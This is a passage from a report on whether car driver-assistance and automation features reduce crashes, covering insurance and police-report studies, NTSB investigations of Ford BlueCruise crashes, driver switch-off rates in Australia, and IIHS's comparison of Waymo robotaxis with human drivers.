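| Acceptability | How useful and easy people expect the system to be before trying it | Trustworthiness, acceptance |
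| Automation surprise | How often the car surprises the driver, and how seriously | All four |

The second row could fill the gap in Regulation 171. An authority could test drivers' understanding, instead of relying on written accounts of it, by requiring, for example, that no more than 15% of drivers mistake the mode. Schömig and colleagues already use that figure as their failure limit.

But CERTAIN has not set any limits yet. Partners and human-factors experts chose the measures and links in a workshop and follow-up meetings, and no experiment has tested whether cars that score well on them crash less. The framework also has no rule for when the goals conflict. A car could increase trust while becoming less safe, as the adaptive system at Tsukuba did. CERTAIN also judges trustworthiness by the driver's awareness, workload and opinion of the system, although trustworthiness depends on how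 reliably the system works.

Hentati and colleagues say the project will define pass and fail criteria and refine its interfaces with older, disabled and novice drivers as well as experienced ones. Its test cases include unscheduled handovers and software updates, which can change a system the driver has already learned. If the criteria are strict enough to fail a car that drivers like, they will give authorities a basis for rejecting cars that neither an audit of the design process nor a warning timetable provides.

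## Do cars with these features crash less?

Regulators and rating bodies expect fewer crashes from cars that keep their drivers attentive and informed. Researchers mostly use insurance claims and police reports to study whether driving automation systems prevent crashes.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. It compares the claim rates of cars that have a feature with those of similar cars that lack it. The most useful claims are for property damage liability, which pays for damage the insured car does to other people's vehicles, such as when it hits the car ahead. But claims do not show what kind of road the crash happened on (IIHS, 2024). Partial automation is mainly for motorways, and many claims are for low-speed collisions, so a benefit on motorways could easily be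 undetectable in the overall claim rate.

Police reports describe the type of crash and usually the road, so researchers can limit their count to crashes that a system might have prevented. The drawback is a smaller sample.

Neither source shows whether the system was on. Manufacturers can tell researchers which cars left the factory with it, but the NTSB found that no American rule requires a car to record what its partial automation was doing before a crash. This matters because some drivers use these systems far more than others. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites a study in which Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version, with individuals ranging from 0.2% to 65%. In another study, Super Cruise had never been used in 28% of the General Motors cars that had it. If a system halved the relevant crashes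 while it was on, and drivers used it for a fifth of their motorway miles, their rate of those crashes would fall by only 10%.

The possible gain from partial automation is also limited. Cicchino calculates that only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were of the kind it might prevent, which are rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstate highways. If drivers used it for half their interstate miles, it could affect at most 3% of police-reported crashes.

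### Two carmakers, two kinds of data

HLDI's studies of BMW and Nissan cars, published in 2021, added features one at a time. The table shows the change in property damage liability claims compared with cars that had none of them:

| Features | Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | BMW and Mini, 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% fewer | 13% fewer |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | No further gain | 25% fewer |
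| The same, with lane centring as well | No further gain | No further gain |

Cicchino found that better emergency braking, rather than adaptive cruise control, may explain some or all of the extra reduction behind BMW's 25% figure. On BMWs with adaptive cruise control, emergency braking used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds. On some models without adaptive cruise control, it worked only up to 35 mph (56 km/h).

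Cicchino, of IIHS, then studied the same models using police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. She counted only motorway crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

She left out BMW's rear-end crashes because of the difference in braking. The lane-departure crash rate was 11% lower for BMWs with partial automation than for those with only lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts over a line. The margin of error ran from 32% lower to 17% higher, so it is unclear whether lane centring helped.

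The Nissan results looked much better. Rogues with emergency braking had a 49% lower rate of rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash-prevention features. The rate was 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation. ProPILOT cars also had 25% fewer lane-departure crashes per mile than cars with lane departure prevention alone. ProPILOT's advantage over the emergency features was borderline statistically significant for both types of crash.

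### Why the Nissan result did not hold up

Cicchino repeated the analysis on roads with limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers rarely use partial automation there, and below 37 mph (60 km/h) ProPILOT centres the car only when it is following another vehicle. If the system were preventing crashes, its advantage should have largely disappeared on these roads. It was larger:

| ProPILOT Rogues compared with Rogues that had only the emergency features | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
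|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departures | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Something other than ProPILOT must therefore have kept these cars out of some crashes, possibly their headlights. Many Rogues of those years had headlights that IIHS rated poor, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. The gap in lane departures on motorways was widest in the dark, at 43%. But IIHS research found that better headlights prevent only about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. They explain even less of the difference in rear-end crashes, because the vehicle ahead has tail lights. People who chose to pay for ProPILOT may also have been more careful drivers.

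The check has its own weakness, because Cicchino had each group's total mileage but could not divide it by type of road. People who drive mostly on motorways have the most reason to buy ProPILOT. If they did buy it more often, their cars would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they spent less time there, and their motorway crash rate would look worse than it was, which could hide a real benefit. The check therefore means that the study cannot show that ProPILOT caused the lower crash rates, but it does not show that ProPILOT has no safety benefit. Cicchino similarly concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" of a safety benefit and recommends treating partial automation as a convenience until there is.

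### Newer cars and the missing test

These early systems required hands on the wheel. Later ones may do better, but the little evidence available does not yet show that they do. Cicchino cites a 2022 study that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. She also cites Noah Goodall's 2024 analysis of Tesla's published crash rates, which adjusted for how much of the driving was on motorways and found a smaller gap between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported. In June 2026, Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at IIHS, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring that "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology", according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*.

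HLDI's newest study covers Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 and does not test lane centring. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), cars with front emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage liability claims, and cars with the fullest set of features had 39% fewer. That set included adaptive cruise control, but the largest gains came with emergency braking for pedestrians and for reversing. Adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers brought no further reduction. The alert works only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph (66 to 138 km/h) and may rarely have sounded, so this result does not show that driver monitoring fails.

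*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) sorted reported crashes by their circumstances. Level 2 cars crashed mostly on highways and often in bad weather, with damage to the front. These patterns are useful for choosing test conditions, but without data on miles driven, they cannot show whether the cars crashed more or less often than other cars. The NTSB concluded that the national database of Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete. Ford's cars, for example, do not send the company an alert when an airbag deploys.

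Nobody appears to have published a study of whether Level 2 cars with good safeguards crash less than those with poor ones. Such a study would be the most direct test of the frameworks, which predict that better monitoring, clearer displays and cooperative steering will reduce crashes. Researchers could start with IIHS's ratings, but they would also need to know how many miles each car drove with the system on, and to account for differences between owners of different makes that affect crash rates. Comparing the same cars before and after a software update that tightened the reminders would avoid much of the problem of differing owners.

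Such a study would also need roughly 640 relevant crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between two groups of cars with equal mileage. In Cicchino's study, ProPILOT Rogues had 69 lane-departure crashes on motorways.

### The system that does not wait for permission

Emergency braking clearly reduces crashes. Cicchino's 49% reduction for the Rogue is in line with the 49% to 50% that earlier American studies found across several manufacturers. Taken literally, however, Billings's first principle rules out emergency braking. Partial automation follows the principle because it leaves the driver in command, but researchers have not yet shown that it prevents crashes.

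The contrast supports Inagaki's argument that a car must sometimes act without being asked. It also suggests that if emergency braking makes drivers less attentive, as Japanese regulators feared, the effect on real roads is too small to cancel the benefit.

However, the two kinds of system differ in more than authority. Emergency braking backs up a person who is driving, whereas partial automation needs the driver to monitor it and step in when it fails. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring implies that partial automation will work badly, whoever has the final say. The crash data therefore cannot show that emergency braking succeeds because it takes authority from the driver.

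The studies also don't show whether drivers should be able to cancel an intervention, because they compared cars with and without emergency braking rather than versions that drivers could and could not override. Hard protection against lane changes prevented the most collisions in some of the Tsukuba experiments, but there is no comparable evidence from real roads.

Lane departure prevention also intervenes without the driver's command, but the American studies that Cicchino cites found that it prevented only 7% to 12% of the relevant crashes. One reason may be that only about half of drivers leave it on. In the Rogues she studied, drivers had to switch it on at the start of every trip.

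### Drivers who switch the systems off

*New IAG study* (Hines, 2026) reports how common this is in Australia. The insurer IAG, Queensland University of Technology and the research centre iMOVE analysed 100,000 collisions that police had recorded in two states over 11 years, observed 50 people driving on the road, and surveyed 2,024 drivers of cars with driver assistance.

Each system reduced the type of crash it was meant to prevent. The largest recorded reductions were 40% for sideswipes with lane keeping assistance, 21% for head-on crashes with emergency braking, and 15% for lane-change crashes with blind-spot monitoring. Typical reductions may be smaller. However, 60% of drivers switched systems off and 57% used them regularly, so some regular users must also turn them off at times.

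A consulting firm that IAG hired estimated that these systems could prevent about 7,850 of Australia's roughly 40,000 serious road casualties a year if every car had them and every driver kept them on. Those conditions make the estimate an upper limit. It also assumes that drivers who now switch the systems off would benefit as much as those who keep them on.

The study gives designers reason to worry about drivers trusting a system too little, as well as too much. A driver who turns off emergency braking because it once braked for a shadow loses a proven safety benefit, while one who never uses lane centring loses only comfort, as far as anyone has shown. Drivers have the authority to switch a system off, but designers can choose the default. Ford's emergency braking comes back on every time the car starts, so a driver who dislikes it has to turn it off on every trip. The NTSB wants Ford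 to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running.

### What investigators blame

The NTSB, which investigates why particular crashes happened, has examined several fatal ones in which partial automation was on. In all its investigations before the two Ford cases, the probable cause included a driver who was inattentive or distracted because they relied too much on the automation. Walter Huang, who died at Mountain View in 2018, was playing a game on his phone. In an earlier Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

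The NTSB's most recent report, from March 2026, covers the BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. It divides the responsibility like this:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| The Ford's driver | Distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and too reliant on BlueCruise | Impaired by alcohol and perhaps cannabis, probably using a phone, too reliant on BlueCruise, and driving 27 mph (43 km/h) over the limit |
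| The Ford | Its automation and emergency braking could not detect the stationary car | Its speed control was poorly integrated with BlueCruise, which allowed the excess speed |
| Others | The driver of the stationary car, also impaired, may have stopped in the lane for that reason | None listed |

The San Antonio driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. To understand the Philadelphia crash, investigators put a volunteer in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone held above the steering wheel. The driver-monitoring camera recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

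*Information.* Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the Ford's cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not state the limit. The NTSB says unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that no driver could have read about. Knowing the limit would not have helped in the last seconds, when neither driver was watching the road, but it might have made them more careful beforehand.

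Neither driver was using BlueCruise's cooperative steering. One was not touching the wheel, and the other seemed to be resting her forearms on it.

The NTSB says advertising may contribute to drivers' misconceptions, but does not list it as a cause of either crash. It also cites an IIHS survey in which 52% of one car make's owners, but only 12% of another's, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Design, advertising and differences between the makes' buyers could all contribute to that gap.

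Ford told CNN that the investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reports. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as designed and still let a driver look away for most of 30 seconds. So far, the driver in Philadelphia has been charged with homicide while driving under the influence. The case had no trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday.

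Investigations like these reveal faults that crash rates cannot, but they can't show how common the faults are. The NTSB chose fatal crashes, and nobody investigates the trips on which BlueCruise kept a distracted driver in the lane.

### Removing the driver

Instead of helping people supervise a car, designers can build one that needs no supervision. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It excluded motorways because Waymo did not drive on them without a person at the wheel during that period.

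The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact, while people often do not report crashes at all. The researchers, who work for IIHS, dealt with this in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates from 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 cars, which left 977 incidents.
2. They discarded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or did not involve the automation, as well as two with incomplete descriptions. That left 736.
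3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, and counted both.
4. They kept the 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
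| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is also based on two crashes.

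The third step is the most open to doubt because it relied on judgement and on descriptions that companies had often partly redacted. But only a large error would reverse the result. The researchers judged 64 of 372 Waymo incidents (17%) to be reportable. For Waymo's rate to equal that of human drivers, about 203 (55%) would have to be reportable. Earlier studies that used other methods also found lower crash rates.

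The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less than the average driver in those cities. It cannot settle several other questions:

- *Deaths.* Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over the same distance, so this shows very little.
- *Injuries.* Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which accounts for part of the lower injury rate.
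- *Cyclists.* Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, about as many as human drivers would have had. That is too few to show whether it was safer or more dangerous for them.
- *Roads.* Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not compare the two on the same streets, and the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding areas.
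- *Good drivers.* The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or distracted. Teoh and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how the cars compare with how well a person could drive.
- *Other companies.* Cruise and Zoox did not publish comparable mileage, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates.

The study also does not compare Waymo with partial automation, which drivers use mostly on motorways, a type of road the study left out. Waymo does not rely on a driver, so it avoids the supervision problems that IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) associates with Level 2. Taking the driver out of a BlueCruise car would not achieve the same result, because the car still needs somebody to notice a stationary vehicle ahead.
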